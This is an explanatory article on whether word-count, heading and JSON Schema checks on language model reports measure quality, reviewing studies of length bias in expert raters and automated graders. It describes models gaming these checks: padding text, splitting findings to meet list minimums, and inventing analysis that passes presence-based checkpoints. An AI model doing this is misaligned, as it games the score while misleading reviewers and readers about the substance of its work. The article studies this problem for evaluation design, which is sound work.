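# Do length and schema requirements on language model reports measure quality or reward padding?

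## Length and format checks on model reports, and what they are meant to show

Language models write reports that people and other programs act on. A report may be a form with a dozen fields, a summary of a security incident or a fifty-page research document. Reading every report carefully takes a lot of time, so organisations often use a small program to check each one before it reaches the reader. The program counts the words, looks for certain headings or compares the output with a fixed data format, and rejects any report that does not fit. This is a surface check, meaning that it tests a report's form but not whether its content is right.

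Length and format checks are very easy to run and catch some real failures. It is harder to say how useful a pass is to the reader, who wants to know whether the report is good, because a pass shows only that the report is long enough or has the right format.

### The checks

A minimum length is a lower limit on words, characters or tokens (the word fragments in which a model reads and writes), and a maximum length is an upper limit. A minimum guards against omissions, since a forty-word market analysis has probably left something out, while a maximum guards against reports so long that readers may miss the findings, such as a forty-page analysis. If the instructions state the maximum, the model can plan a shorter text, whereas a hard cap on tokens cuts the text off at the limit, even mid-sentence.

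A program checks for required sections by searching the text for headings such as "Method" or "Limitations" and rejects the report if one is missing. It does not check the text under the headings.

The most elaborate surface check uses a schema, a machine-readable description of the fields, types and counts that an output must have. Developers usually write it in JSON Schema, a standard for describing data in JSON, the text format in which programs commonly exchange named values. A schema for a short security review might look like this:

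```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "summary":  {"type": "string", "minLength": 200},
    "severity": {"enum": ["low", "medium", "high"]},
    "findings": {"type": "array",
                 "items": {"type": "string"},
                 "minItems": 3}
  },
  "required": ["summary", "severity", "findings"]
}
```

Wright, Andrews and Hutton (2022), in *JSON Schema Validation*, define the four keywords that matter most for reports:

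- `required` lists the fields that must be present. An empty value still counts as present, unless another keyword forbids it.
- `enum` lists the permitted values of a field, and the output must equal one of them. The list may include null, or an entry such as "insufficient evidence", which gives the model a way to say that it has nothing to report (an escape value).
- `minLength` sets the smallest number of characters in a string. It counts characters, not words.
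- `minItems` sets the smallest number of entries in a list.

An output has schema validity when it meets every requirement of its schema, but a valid output can still be wrong. Two hundred spaces satisfy the `minLength` above. Three copies of one finding satisfy `minItems`, because duplicates are allowed unless the schema also includes the keyword `uniqueItems`. A severity of "low" is valid even for a vulnerability that exposes every customer record.

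The standard limits validation deliberately. Wright and colleagues warn that structural validation may not be enough for an application to use certain values correctly. Their optional test of e-mail addresses checks only syntax, and they do not expect the software to send a message to see whether the address exists. *JSON Schema* (Dusseault, Wright and Andrews, 2026), a working draft of the next version, explicitly requires a validator to decide from the schema and the input alone, and excludes schemes that consult outside data from its scope. A validator that follows this rule cannot test a claim about the world, because the claim's truth depends on something outside the schema and the input.

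Format still matters a good deal when a program has to process the output. Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025) point out in *JSONSchemaBench* that programs now consume much of what models produce, in work such as data extraction and tool use, and need it in a predefined structure. A billing program that needs a number will fail if it receives a sentence, even an accurate one.

### Shown, enforced, or validated afterwards

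The same schema constraint can be applied in three ways. It can be shown only in the prompt, where the model may or may not follow it. Software can enforce it during generation by blocking tokens that would break the schema, a technique called constrained decoding. Or a program can validate the finished output and prompt the model again if it fails.

AI companies combine these methods differently for different keywords. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Structured outputs* lists `required` and `enum` among the features enforced during generation. Anthropic does not enforce `minLength`, and a raw request that contains it returns an error. Most of Anthropic's helper libraries avoid the error by removing the keyword from the schema and writing the limit into the field's description, where the model can read it. Many of them then check the finished response against the original schema,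 but at least one does not, so nothing enforces or verifies the minimum length for developers who use that library. Anthropic enforces `minItems` only for the values 0 and 1, so the security review's "at least three findings" would reach the model as a request.

AWS, Amazon's cloud service, does not support `minLength` and accepts `minItems` only at 0 or 1. OpenAI's *Structured outputs* supports `minItems` without that restriction on standard models, but its list of supported string constraints omits `minLength`. On models that customers have fine-tuned, OpenAI supports neither. Google's *Structured outputs* also offers schema adherence, and its examples use `required` and `enum`.

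Length limits and required fields can appear in the same schema, but they constrain the model quite differently. When the schema is enforced, the model must include every required field, even if it has nothing to put there. With these providers, a minimum length is mostly an instruction that is checked after the model has written its output, so the model can fall short of it.

Schema enforcement also has gaps. Anthropic says output may not match the schema if the model refuses on safety grounds, reaches the token limit before finishing, or returns `enum` values with different capitalization. OpenAI still offers an older setting, JSON mode, which produces well-formed JSON but does not enforce a schema, so the company recommends using a validation library and possibly retries.

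### Filter, measure, target

People use the same check for three purposes, and a check that works well for one can be nearly worthless for another.

A check can act as a filter that stops broken output from being passed on. According to Anthropic, a developer who relies on prompting alone may get JSON that does not parse, missing fields, or text where a number belongs. Other failures include empty responses, one-line apologies in place of a report, and documents that stop mid-sentence. A minimum length catches many of these. A filter works if most of what it rejects deserved rejection, even if some of what it passes is bad.

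A check becomes a measure when people use its results to judge quality. For example, a team might announce that 98% of its model's reports pass validation, or choose between two models by their pass rates. This works only if good reports pass clearly more often than bad ones. OpenAI does not claim this for its own feature, and tells developers that structured outputs "can still contain mistakes". Geng and colleagues likewise score schema compliance separately from answer quality.

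A check becomes a target when the writer works to meet it, as when an instruction asks for at least 800 words or training rewards length. In practice, the same number can be both. A developer adds `minLength` to catch truncated summaries, the helper library copies the number into the field description, and the model writes to meet it. This also applies to enforced schemas, because Anthropic automatically adds a prompt explaining the expected format to every such request. Making a field name a target is harmless because the developer wants exactly that name, but a writer can reach a character count without doing any more of the work the developer had in mind.

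### What an expert reviewer would assess

An expert reviewing a report judges, roughly, whether its claims are correct, it covers what matters, its analysis offers insight, its material is relevant to the request, and a reader can follow it. Recent evaluations of research reports divide quality in similar ways. *Nomad* (2026) assesses factual support separately from analytical quality, originality, coverage, actionability and presentation. *DEER* (2025), a benchmark for expert-level reports, scores five dimensions, including how well the report fulfils the request and how sound its analysis is. A separate module extracts claims and checks them against the cited sources. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) scores four criteria from 0 to 4. Its top mark for expression requires a text free of redundancy, and serious repetition earns one of the lowest marks, so a padded report should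 lose points, at least in principle.

In all three, a language model acts as an automated grader and applies the criteria. The lists therefore record what the designers want from an expert reader, but they are not evidence of how human experts mark.

*PseudoBench* (2026) studies how automated research tools can feed pseudoscience. One of its grading prompts scores how complete, formal and paper-like a document is, and instructs the grader: "Do not evaluate whether the report content is true, scientific, or credible." A document can earn 5 out of 5 if it has the key sections and is close to a proper research paper in structure, so a well-organised defence of a perpetual motion machine could get full marks. This score is meant to measure only appearance. A word count or a search for headings is a cruder measure of appearance, but the people who use it often take the result as a sign of substance.

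Of the five qualities, coverage and readability are the most likely to affect a report's length and structure. A report that covers eight topics will tend to be longer than one that covers three, and headings help readers find what they need. Length and structure may well correlate with quality, then, in reports whose writers were not trying to meet a numerical target.

### Proxies, padding and reward hacking

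A proxy is a measurable stand-in for something that is hard to measure. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), gives a formal account of how models exploit imperfect scores. For a prompt x and an output y, let q(x, y) be the quality the developers actually want and s(x, y) the score they can compute. The proxy is misspecified whenever s does not rank outputs in the same order as q. The survey also defines a proxy gap, q(x, y) − s(x, y), which makes sense only if q and s are on the same scale. Comparing rankings does not require a shared scale.

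With a minimum of 800 words, a report scores s = 1 if it meets the minimum and s = 0 if it doesn't. The score reflects nothing else a reviewer might care about, so a fabricated report of 900 words scores 1, the same as a careful report of that length, while a careful report of 700 words scores 0.

Padding is text or list entries that increase a report's length or number of entries without adding correct, relevant content. It may be repeated, copied from the source or invented. Repetition wastes the reader's time, but a finding invented to fill out a list can do more harm by sending an engineer to look for a fault that does not exist.

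Reward hacking means raising the measured score in ways that do not serve what the score was meant to measure. Wang and colleagues cite a stricter definition, under which optimising the proxy must also lower performance on the true objective. A paragraph of harmless repetition that brings a report up to a minimum length leaves its facts unchanged, so it is reward hacking in the broad sense but only arguably in the strict one. The broad sense suits reports better, because a misleading pass is a problem even when the text is no worse than before. Neither definition requires the model to have a motive. If it stretches two findings into three because the prompt mentioned three, it has still raised the score.

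The survey relates this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Early in training, high scores tend to accompany real quality. Under stronger optimisation, the model moves towards kinds of output that the evaluator rarely encountered, and for these, high scores are no longer a reliable sign of quality.

### How much a pass is worth

Whether a check works as a measure depends on one ratio:

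P(pass | good) / P(pass | bad)

The likelihood ratio of a check is the share of good reports that pass it divided by the share of bad reports that pass it. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a report is good after it passes equal the prior odds multiplied by this ratio. A pass therefore leaves the odds unchanged if the ratio is 1 and lowers them if the ratio is below 1.

A minimum length can filter out some reports and still be a poor measure of quality. In an invented example, a model writes 1,000 reports, of which 700 are good, and a minimum length rejects 63 of them.

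| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good reports | 697 | 3 | 700 |
| Bad reports | 240 | 60 | 300 |
| All reports | 937 | 63 | 1,000 |

Sixty of the 63 rejections are correct (95%), so the check works well as a filter and will impress anyone who judges it by the reports it rejects. But of the 937 reports that pass, 697 (74%) are good, compared with 70% before the check. Good reports are about 1.24 times as likely to pass as bad ones (0.996 / 0.80). Most bad reports are bad for reasons unrelated to their length, and four out of five of them pass.

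For 95% of the passing reports to be good, good reports would have to pass at about 8 times the rate of bad ones. Even a check that never rejected a good report would need to reject about 88% of the bad ones to reach that ratio, and this check rejects 20%.

If every writer learns of the minimum and meets it, all 1,000 reports pass, the ratio falls to 1, and the share of good reports among those that pass returns to 70%. If instead the three short good reports stay short and every bad one is lengthened to meet the minimum, the ratio is just below 1 and the share is 69.9%.

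This assumes that the 60 short, bad reports are still bad after they are lengthened, and they may not be. A minimum length might lead the writer to add the missing analysis, in which case the requirement has improved the reports by serving as an instruction. A pass would still not help anyone tell a good report from a bad one, because every report passes. A pass rate of 100% is also no reason to delete the check, because the next empty file will fail it as earlier ones did.

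## Whether expert reviewers rate longer reports higher

A minimum length can only measure quality if the reports that experts rate highly also tend to be longer. Experts choosing between two answers to the same question often pick the longer one. The evidence for a length effect is much weaker when experts score each answer separately, or when researchers control for which model wrote it. When one research team deliberately made the weaker answer longer, lawyers stopped preferring the better answer.

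Comparisons between reports on the same task matter most. A merger takes more words to analyse than a parking fine, so if lawyers give higher scores to work on mergers, length and ratings will correlate across tasks even if no lawyer cares about length. Someone setting a minimum length for incident summaries needs to know whether the longer of two summaries of the same incident is usually better.

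### Choosing between two answers

In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 51 practising lawyers, with a median of ten years' experience, to judge answers to 30 legal tasks. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, wrote the answers from prompts that asked for excellent, good or intermediate work on six qualities, including analytical depth, precision and completeness. On each task, a lawyer either compared three answers in pairs or scored each one against a rubric, a list of criteria that add or deduct points.

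In the paired comparisons, the lawyers chose the answer from the higher quality level 66.9% of the time. The higher-level answer was also longer in 99.3% of pairs, so the lawyers chose the longer answer about two-thirds of the time. Excellent answers were typically twice as long as intermediate ones on the same task.

The preference nearly vanished when lawyers used the rubrics. The answer from the higher level scored better only 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half, even though the answers differed in length as before. Perhaps lawyers pay less attention to length when working through criteria. But the rubrics may also have been too coarse to show real differences, since about three quarters of the comparisons on individual criteria were ties. A paired comparison took a median of 1.9 minutes and a rubric score took 4.7, and Yang and colleagues suggest that paired comparisons may be faster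 partly because lawyers take shortcuts such as favouring the longer answer.

The size of the length gap hardly mattered. In the quarter of pairs with the smallest gaps (up to 337 words), lawyers chose the higher-quality answer 64.0% of the time. In the quarter with the largest gaps (962 to 3,171 words), they chose it 65.7% of the time. If lawyers were crediting each additional passage of analysis, a gap of 2,000 words should count for more than a gap of 200. They seem to have responded more to which answer was longer than to how much longer it was.

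Clinicians in *MedArena* (2026) also tended to prefer longer answers. The median preferred answer was 4,386 characters long, about 15% longer than the median rejected answer, at 3,804. The researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which estimates the strength of each language model from its wins and losses, and added style features as predictors. In this model, length had a coefficient near zero, with a wide confidence interval, but the amount of bold text and the number of lists still predicted which answer won.

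This adjustment can hide a real length effect, though. If a language model wins partly because its long answers impress clinicians, the analysis counts that advantage as part of the model's strength. *MedArena* still shows that length adds little to predictions of which answer clinicians prefer once the analysis accounts for the model and its formatting.

Scientists' votes show even less of a length effect. *SciArena* (2025) is a platform where researchers compare answers based on the scientific literature. Its designers convert the answers to a standard format to reduce differences in style, and they report reduced length bias. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) re-analysed the votes, again controlling for which models wrote the two answers, and found no statistically significant effect of length (−1.2 percentage points). Answers with more semantically unique content had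 a significant advantage of 4.2 points.

### Scoring single answers and full reports

*Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026) measured how ratings of diabetes counselling answers varied with length. Three blinded raters scored each answer, from a chatbot or a clinician, on overall quality and five narrower qualities, such as clinical accuracy and clarity. An extra 100 words was associated with a rise of 0.07 points in the overall score of the chatbot's answers (95% confidence interval −0.06 to 0.21) and a fall of about 0.06 points for the clinicians' answers. None of the twelve associations between length and score was significant. The largest, 0.13 points per 100 words, was for the chatbot's adherence to guidelines, which length might be expected to improve because a longer answer has room for more of the recommended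 steps. The regression accounts for differences between raters and between responses but doesn't compare only answers to the same question, so it is weaker evidence about length within a task.

All of these answers are short compared with the reports written by research agents, which are AI systems that search for sources over many steps and write up what they find. For *DeepResearch Bench*, Du, Xu and colleagues (2025) recruited more than 70 annotators with master's degrees and relevant expertise to score full reports. Four research agents each wrote one report for each of 50 Chinese-language tasks, and three experts per task scored all four reports on comprehensiveness, insight, instruction-following, readability and overall quality. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) put the average length of the 200 reports at about 18,000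 tokens and the median at about 9,600.

Du and colleagues gathered these scores to validate an automated grader, and they compared the experts with the grader rather than the scores with report length. Looking for a length effect in these scores would be somewhat difficult. Experts agreed with one another on only 68.44% of paired preferences, and they agreed so poorly on 13 of the 50 tasks that Du and colleagues dropped those tasks from part of the analysis. Four different agents wrote the four reports on each task, so a longer report might score well simply because a better agent wrote it.

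The experts also spent an average of only about 22 minutes on each report (an hour and a half per set of four), while Du and colleagues estimate that a thorough review usually takes 30 to 60 minutes. Reviewers in a hurry have more reason to rely on how thorough a report looks.

Chen and colleagues have since built a set of expert-scored reports that researchers could use to separate the effect of length from the effect of which model wrote the report. Four models wrote 640 reports on 40 tasks, using four styles of prompt, so each model wrote about each task four times. If the prompt styles led to different lengths, researchers could compare a model's longer reports on a task with its shorter ones.

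### Making the weaker answer longer

Yang and colleagues went beyond correlation by reversing the lengths in some of their pairs. They kept the excellent answer and had the model rewrite the weaker one to a target of

T = 2w_E − w_B

words, where w_E is the length of the excellent answer and w_B the original length of the weaker one. If the excellent answer had 2,000 words and the weaker one 1,000, the target was 3,000. The gap stayed at 1,000 words, but the weaker answer was now the longer. The researchers added the word count to the original prompt and accepted the first complete answer that came within 5% of the target and was longer than the excellent one. Twelve of the original lawyers then judged pairs that they had already judged at the original lengths.

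| Excellent answer against | Judgements | Chose excellent, original lengths | Chose excellent, reversed lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate | 180 | 74.4% | 42.8% |
| Good | 120 | 64.2% | 45.0% |
| Either | 300 | 70.3% | 43.7% |

The overall drop was 26.7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 11.3 to 41.1. To estimate how much of the original preference goes with length, Yang and colleagues used a simple model:

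p_before = 0.5 + Q + L  
p_after = 0.5 + Q − L

Here p is the share of judgements that favour the excellent answer, L is the part of its advantage associated with length, and Q is the rest. Solving the equations gives L = 13.3 points and Q = 7.0 points. About 66% of the original 20.3-point advantage is therefore associated with length, although the confidence interval runs from 43.5% to 94.2%.

The estimate assumes that rewriting the weaker answer changed only its length, which is a strong assumption. A language model that has to turn 1,000 words into 3,000 may pad, but it may also add analysis missing from the first version, in which case the lawyers were right to change their minds. Yang and colleagues say explicitly that their estimate does not separate length bias from differences in substance. The result is still strong evidence that a lawyer's preference between two answers can change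 when the weaker one gets longer, even though the model is still prompted to produce weaker work.

### Better content or an impression of thoroughness

Reviewers may rate a longer report higher because it contains more of what they wanted, such as a risk that the shorter report missed, which makes it more useful. They may also rate it higher just because it looks more thorough, especially if they are skimming, even when it is no more useful.

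Some evidence supports the first explanation. The re-analysis of SciArena votes found an advantage for unique content but none for length. Evidence from automated scores is mixed. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) found that longer reports from two research agents met somewhat more criteria and attributed this to coverage, while *DEER* found almost no correlation between length and score.

But experts may need far fewer words than models to cover the same content. *Legal Research Bench* (2026) compared models' answers to legal questions with reference answers by experts. The experts' answers averaged 536 words, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's averaged about 2,320. Most of the extra length came from headings, background and step-by-step treatment of undisputed points. An expert answer of average length would fail a 600-word minimum.

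Models in that benchmark that wrote longer answers tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of about 0.7). Accuracy here is a benchmark score rather than a lawyer's rating, and the researchers think the correlation reflects the models' ability rather than their verbosity. GPT-5.5 had the second-highest accuracy, though its answers were among the shortest, at about 990 words. Stronger models may tend to write more, so the correlation doesn't show that longer answers would make a weaker model more accurate.

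Doctors who edit a model's answers also tend to remove text. In *Editing with AI* (2025), doctors could revise a model's answers to patients' questions before approving them. They changed only 34 of 144, and the edits typically shortened the answers, from an average of 355.7 characters to 264.1. One doctor complained that AI answers were usually lengthy. Since the doctors left most answers alone, the length was probably more a nuisance than a serious fault.

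Citations, like length, may make a report seem thorough. In *OmniScientist* (2025), evaluators of literature reviews consistently preferred responses with more citations, often over selective reviews with deeper analysis. The researchers interpret this as a bias towards apparent comprehensiveness. In the re-analysis of SciArena votes, however, a higher total number of citations slightly reduced an answer's chance of winning.

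To separate the two explanations, researchers need to change length and content independently. They could take one report and prepare three further versions:

- a padded version, which repeats and rephrases the original without adding any facts
- a condensed version, which makes every relevant point in fewer words
- an extended version, as long as the padded one, which adds relevant material that the original lacks

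A separate expert would confirm that the padded and condensed versions contain the same points as the original. Each reviewer would then score one version without knowing that others exist. Reviewers are rewarding length itself if the padded version scores higher than the original, and content if the extended version scores higher than the padded one. Both could happen at once, and comparing the scores would show the size of each effect.

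Whether experts rate longer reports higher also affects how well their ratings can validate a minimum length. If experts rate padded reports higher, their ratings will correlate with length even where the extra length adds nothing, and the minimum will seem to be a better measure of quality than it is.

### Experts and lay readers

Lay readers can also favour longer answers. In *PARIKSHA*, Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024) collected about 90,000 human judgements of answers from 30 models in ten Indian languages. The questions covered health, finance and local culture. Three native speakers, not selected for expertise in these subjects, judged each pair of answers on a smartphone.

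The annotators and the automated grader, GPT-4, both slightly preferred longer answers, the annotators a little more so. The preference grew with the difference in length, then weakened once the difference passed 100 words. Watts and colleagues limited answers to 300 words and suspect that some of the longest contained gibberish, because the models of the time were weak in the languages tested. If so, readers who preferred longer answers still rejected them when the text was visibly broken. Current models rarely produce gibberish, so the preference may not weaken in the same way for their longest answers.

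Citations again provide the best hint that experts are harder to impress than the general public. In a Bradley–Terry analysis, the number of citations had a coefficient of 0.039 in *SciArena* and 0.209 in Search Arena, a general-purpose platform. The platforms also differ in their questions and how they present answers, so expertise may not explain the gap. A fair test would show both groups the same long and short answers.

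### When writing took effort

Length used to be a more reasonable filter for human writing because filling a page took work, especially for someone with little to say. Suppose a journal requires reviews of at least 500 words. A reviewer who has read the paper closely needs 40 minutes to write that much, while one who has only skimmed it needs two hours to invent 500 plausible words. If neither will spend more than an hour, only the careful reviewer meets the minimum.

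More generally, let c be the cost per word to a careful reviewer, k the cost per word to a careless one, and B the most that either is willing to spend. A minimum of n words separates them when

cn ≤ B < kn

With a language model, careful and careless reviewers can both reach 500 words with almost no effort, so the second inequality fails and the minimum no longer separates them. Raising the minimum to 1,000 words does not help, because the extra 500 also take almost no effort, and it may burden reviewers who still write their own reviews.

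In *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models*, Lu, Xu and colleagues write that length, poor grammar and irrelevance to the paper can no longer be used to filter out low-quality peer reviews. They compare two reviews of a paper submitted to a machine learning conference in 2020, which differ in ways that a word count doesn't measure. The human reviewer doubts that the results are significant and points to a textbook exercise that already covers part of the problem. GPT-4's review praises a valuable theoretical contribution and asks for more complex architectures and a broader evaluation, advice that would suit many papers.

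Lu and colleagues propose scoring a review by how much it helps a language model predict what another reviewer wrote about the same paper. One version of the method gives no credit for what the model could already predict from the paper's abstract, so a reviewer gains little by paraphrasing it. In their experiments, human reviews scored highest on average, followed by GPT-4's and then GPT-3.5's. However, they also cite a survey in which over 80% of participants found GPT-generated feedback more beneficial than feedback from at least some human reviewers.

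A similar dispute arose earlier over automated essay scoring. Critics objected that the software rewarded length, since students could learn to write longer essays without writing any better. Defenders replied that length and skill correlate among writers who don't pad, because a stronger student can usually develop an argument further in a timed exam. Length may also bias human judges. Yang and colleagues cite Fleckenstein and colleagues (2020) as evidence that it can influence human preferences.

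Both sides can be right, because Goodhart's law applies to students too, and the correlation may weaken once they write to reach a word count. A language model's writing skill need not limit the length of its answers. Yang and colleagues got longer answers by adding a word count to the prompt.

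## Whether automated graders reward added text

Most teams cannot pay lawyers or doctors to read every report, so they often rely on an automated grader. A grader that favours longer reports can make a minimum length look more useful than it is, as can an expert reviewer with the same preference.

Some researchers compare reports that happen to differ in length, while others lengthen a report without adding content and grade it again. Only the second method can show that a grader rewards the added text itself.

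Longer research reports scored higher in two of three comparisons. When one research team deliberately added irrelevant and repeated text, scores rose little or not at all. On-topic filler is more worrying because some graders clearly favour it in short answers.

### Comparing reports of different lengths

*ResearchRubrics* grades reports on 101 research requests, each with 20 to 43 criteria that people wrote by hand. Criterion i has a weight wᵢ between −5 and 5. The grader sets mᵢ to 1 if the report satisfies the criterion, 0.5 if it partly does and 0 if it doesn't. The score is

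score = Σ wᵢmᵢ / Σ (positive wᵢ)

Negative weights belong to faults such as factual errors or verbosity.

The correlation between a report's length in tokens and its score was about 0.24 to 0.28 for the research agents from Google and OpenAI. At 0.28, length accounts for roughly 8% of the variation in scores. The correlation was lowest for Perplexity's agent, whose reports averaged about 1,800 words, compared with 6,300 for OpenAI's and 7,500 for Google's.

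*ResearchRubrics* attributes the correlation partly to coverage, but accepts that length bias could also affect judgements on individual criteria. It calls for experiments that vary length while holding information constant. Each agent wrote only one report per request, so these correlations also don't separate the effect of length from differences between requests.

*DEER* found almost no association between word count and average report quality in 800 reports, which came from 16 systems that each answered the same 50 requests. The linear correlation was −0.02, and the rank correlation was 0.10, which is statistically significant but tiny. Strong correlations in opposite directions on different requests could have cancelled out, so the researchers also calculated a correlation for each request. The linear correlation was between −0.2 and 0.2 on 36 of the 50 requests. With only 16 reports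 per request, the other 14 correlations could easily fall outside that range by chance.

*RubricAtlas* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest association. It takes recurring questions from 3,079 Chinese financial reports by professional analysts and breaks each into yes-or-no checkpoints. For an oil and gas producer, one question is which capabilities give the firm an advantage over its peers, and the checkpoints include whether the report names those peers and gives comparable figures for them. Ten language models, working as research agents, wrote reports on 99 tasks. Two graders, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GPT-6-luna, scored each report's completeness from 0 to 100.

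Each one-unit increase in the natural logarithm of length, which makes a report about 2.7 times as long, was associated with a rise of 9.2 points under DeepSeek and 5.7 under GPT-6-luna. Doubling the length was therefore associated with a rise of about 6.4 points under DeepSeek (9.2 × ln 2) and 4.0 under GPT-6-luna. These differences are large for this benchmark, where only about 10 points separate the best agent from the worst under DeepSeek.

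DeepSeek gave higher scores overall than the other grader, and the gap was larger for agents that wrote more (a correlation of 0.82 across the ten agents). A team could therefore see a stronger or weaker length effect just by changing its grader.

### How the scoring affects the result

These benchmarks may disagree partly because *RubricAtlas* accounts for differences between agents, while *DEER* pools its 16 systems. In *DEER*, models that reasoned without searching the web scored higher on report quality than models that searched or worked as research agents. If the systems that searched also wrote longer reports, their lower scores could hide a benefit from length within each system.

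The scoring rules matter too. *RubricAtlas* and *ResearchRubrics* rely heavily on presence-based criteria, which a report satisfies by containing something. Suppose each relevant passage has a probability p of satisfying a given criterion. A report with n such passages satisfies it with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each passage independently has a 5% chance of covering a given point, a report with ten passages has a 40% chance of covering it, and one with twenty has a 64% chance. The longer report deserves its higher score here because it covers more.

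Graders make mistakes, however. If each passage of filler has a 1% chance of leading the grader to mark a criterion as met when it isn't, forty passages give a 33% chance of undeserved credit. This mistake is more likely when the filler is on topic, because it then uses the vocabulary of a real answer.

Under *DEER*'s scoring rules, extra text helps mainly if it fills an important gap. *DEER* scores each report from 1 to 10 on 101 fixed items. Some items assess coverage, while others assess how well the report handles what it contains, so a weak extra section can lower the score. Even on coverage, a report that misses one core element cannot reach the top two bands, however many minor points it includes.

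The length analysis leaves out *DEER*'s two scores for external information, and one of them depends directly on quantity. The benchmark counts a report's supported claims, together with claims that need no outside support, and converts the count N into a score:

score = min(⌊(N − 1) / 15⌋ + 1, 10)

The brackets mean rounding down. A report with 60 such claims gets 4 out of 10, and one with 120 gets 8. The count includes restatements in introductions and conclusions, so a closing summary that repeats the findings can raise the count. The near-zero correlation therefore applies to *DEER*'s report-quality scores but perhaps not to its overall score.

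### Padding and deleting text in the same report

Wang and colleagues also edited reports to see how the scores would change. They took 30 reports, from three agents on ten tasks, and made three kinds of edit:

- They deleted every passage that answered one particular question.
- They added 40% more text from reports in an unrelated area of research.
- They duplicated existing paragraphs.

After each edit, both graders marked the whole report again.

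Deleting the answer to a question lowered that question's average completeness score, on a scale from 0 to 1, from 0.64 to 0.21 under DeepSeek and from 0.57 to 0.19 under GPT-6-luna. Scores fell on 20 of the 27 questions in this analysis under DeepSeek and on 22 under GPT-6-luna. Scores on questions that shared none of the deleted text changed by about 0.03, roughly as much as when the graders marked an unedited report twice. This suggests the graders were responding to the missing analysis and not simply to a shorter report.

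Padding had no detectable effect. The table gives the change in the 100-point score, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Grader | Irrelevant text added | Paragraphs duplicated |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | +1.1 (−0.9 to 3.2) | +0.5 (−1.3 to 2.5) |
| GPT-6-luna | +0.8 (−1.4 to 3.0) | 0.0 (−2.1 to 2.1) |

These figures compare each padded report's score with the original's score from a second marking. DeepSeek's scores for the unedited reports fell by 2.5 points in the second marking, which used slightly shorter wording for some of the criteria. Comparing against the first marking would have made padding seem to lower DeepSeek's scores.

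Thirty reports are too few to rule out a modest reward for padding. If padding raised DeepSeek's scores as much as length in general appears to, 40% more text would add about 3.1 points (9.2 × ln 1.4). That is just inside the confidence interval for irrelevant text but outside the one for duplicated paragraphs. The same calculation for GPT-6-luna gives 1.9 points, inside both of its intervals. Wang and colleagues therefore say that the test excludes only effects above about 3 points.

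The grading method also makes these kinds of padding easy to ignore, because the grader first selects the passages relevant to a question and then checks only those. It is unlikely to select text from an unrelated field, and repeating a paragraph earns no extra credit on a yes-or-no checkpoint. The grader could still select on-topic filler, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge they did not test.

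Invented analysis might score even higher, because the completeness score measures whether a report contains the required material, not whether it is correct. A fabricated comparison with three named competitors could pass the same checkpoints as a real one. Wang and colleagues assess faults in evidence and reasoning separately, but they leave those results out of the score because the two graders agreed poorly on individual faults.

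Human agreement with the graders was also only moderate. The first author, a finance graduate student, judged 300 checkpoints without seeing the graders' decisions and agreed with DeepSeek on 74% and GPT-6-luna on 72%. The sample was chosen to include many checkpoints on which the graders disagreed, so agreement on typical checkpoints may be higher.

### On-topic filler

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) paired 50 short answers with on-topic expansions about 2.8 times as long. The expansions were meant to be no better than the originals, so an unbiased grader should have called each pair a tie. He measured bias as the share of pairs in which the grader chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one.

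Llama 3.3-70B (+0.44), Gemini 2.5 Pro (+0.40) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (+0.24) tended to choose the longer version. GPT-4o was close to neutral (−0.04), and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured the shorter version (−0.12). With only 50 pairs, the margin of error can be as large as 0.28, so the preferences of Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro are clear, but those of GPT-4o and Claude are consistent with no bias.

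Soumik also cut the ends off some answers and had the graders compare them with the complete versions. Each of the five graders chose the complete answer in at least 88% of the 25 pairs. A grader can evidently detect missing content and still give credit for filler. A team that tests its grader only by deleting text would miss the credit it gives for filler.

This is the closest available evidence on empty expansion, but the setup differs considerably from grading a research report. The answers were short, the graders chose between two texts instead of applying detailed criteria, and all five models are more than a year old. Someone could run the missing test on full reports, using the instruction in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) to have a model add sentences that are relevant to the topic but only repeat what the text already says.

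Formatting had an even larger effect than length in Soumik's experiments. When the content was identical, four of the five graders strongly preferred answers with Markdown formatting, such as headings and lists, over plain prose, with bias scores from +0.40 to +0.76. On a sample of 30 pairs, those four chose the formatted version 73% to 97% of the time, while two human annotators chose it 57% of the time on average. Requiring section headings could therefore raise a report's score even if the text under them stays the same.

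### Graders that penalise length

Length bias can also run the other way. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) uses a measure that can detect either direction:

length bias = accuracy when the better answer is longer − accuracy when the better answer is shorter

A positive result means that the grader favours long answers, and a negative one means that it favours short answers.

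*One Bias After Another* (2026) reports results that allow a similar calculation for reward models, which developers train to score other models' answers. Five reward models had to choose between correct and incorrect solutions to school maths problems. The model based on DeBERTa, an older and smaller language model, was right 83.7% of the time when the correct solution was verbose and 49.5% when it was concise, a difference of +34 points. The other four did better when the correct solution was concise. One of them, AllenAI-Llama-8B, was right 56.2% of the time with verbose solutions and 81.2% with concise ones, a difference of −25 points.

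The prompt that produced the verbose solutions asked for more explanation and context, so they were not pure padding. A reader who wanted each step spelled out might reasonably prefer them. But a maths grader should rarely choose a wrong answer over a right one because of the right one's length.

Automated translation metrics can also penalise length. *Penalizing Length* (2025) examined metrics that estimate a translation's quality without a human translation for comparison. These metrics predicted more errors as translations got longer, even in error-free text, and tended to score shorter translations of the same source higher. Extra length is less useful in translation than in research reports, because the source text already determines what the translation should contain.

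A penalty for added text can arise from grader errors. A text satisfies an absence-based criterion by avoiding a fault, and a longer text gives the grader more chances to flag a fault that isn't there. If a grader wrongly flags 2% of correct sentences, a flawless report of 100 sentences will receive about two false flags, and one of 300 sentences will receive about six.

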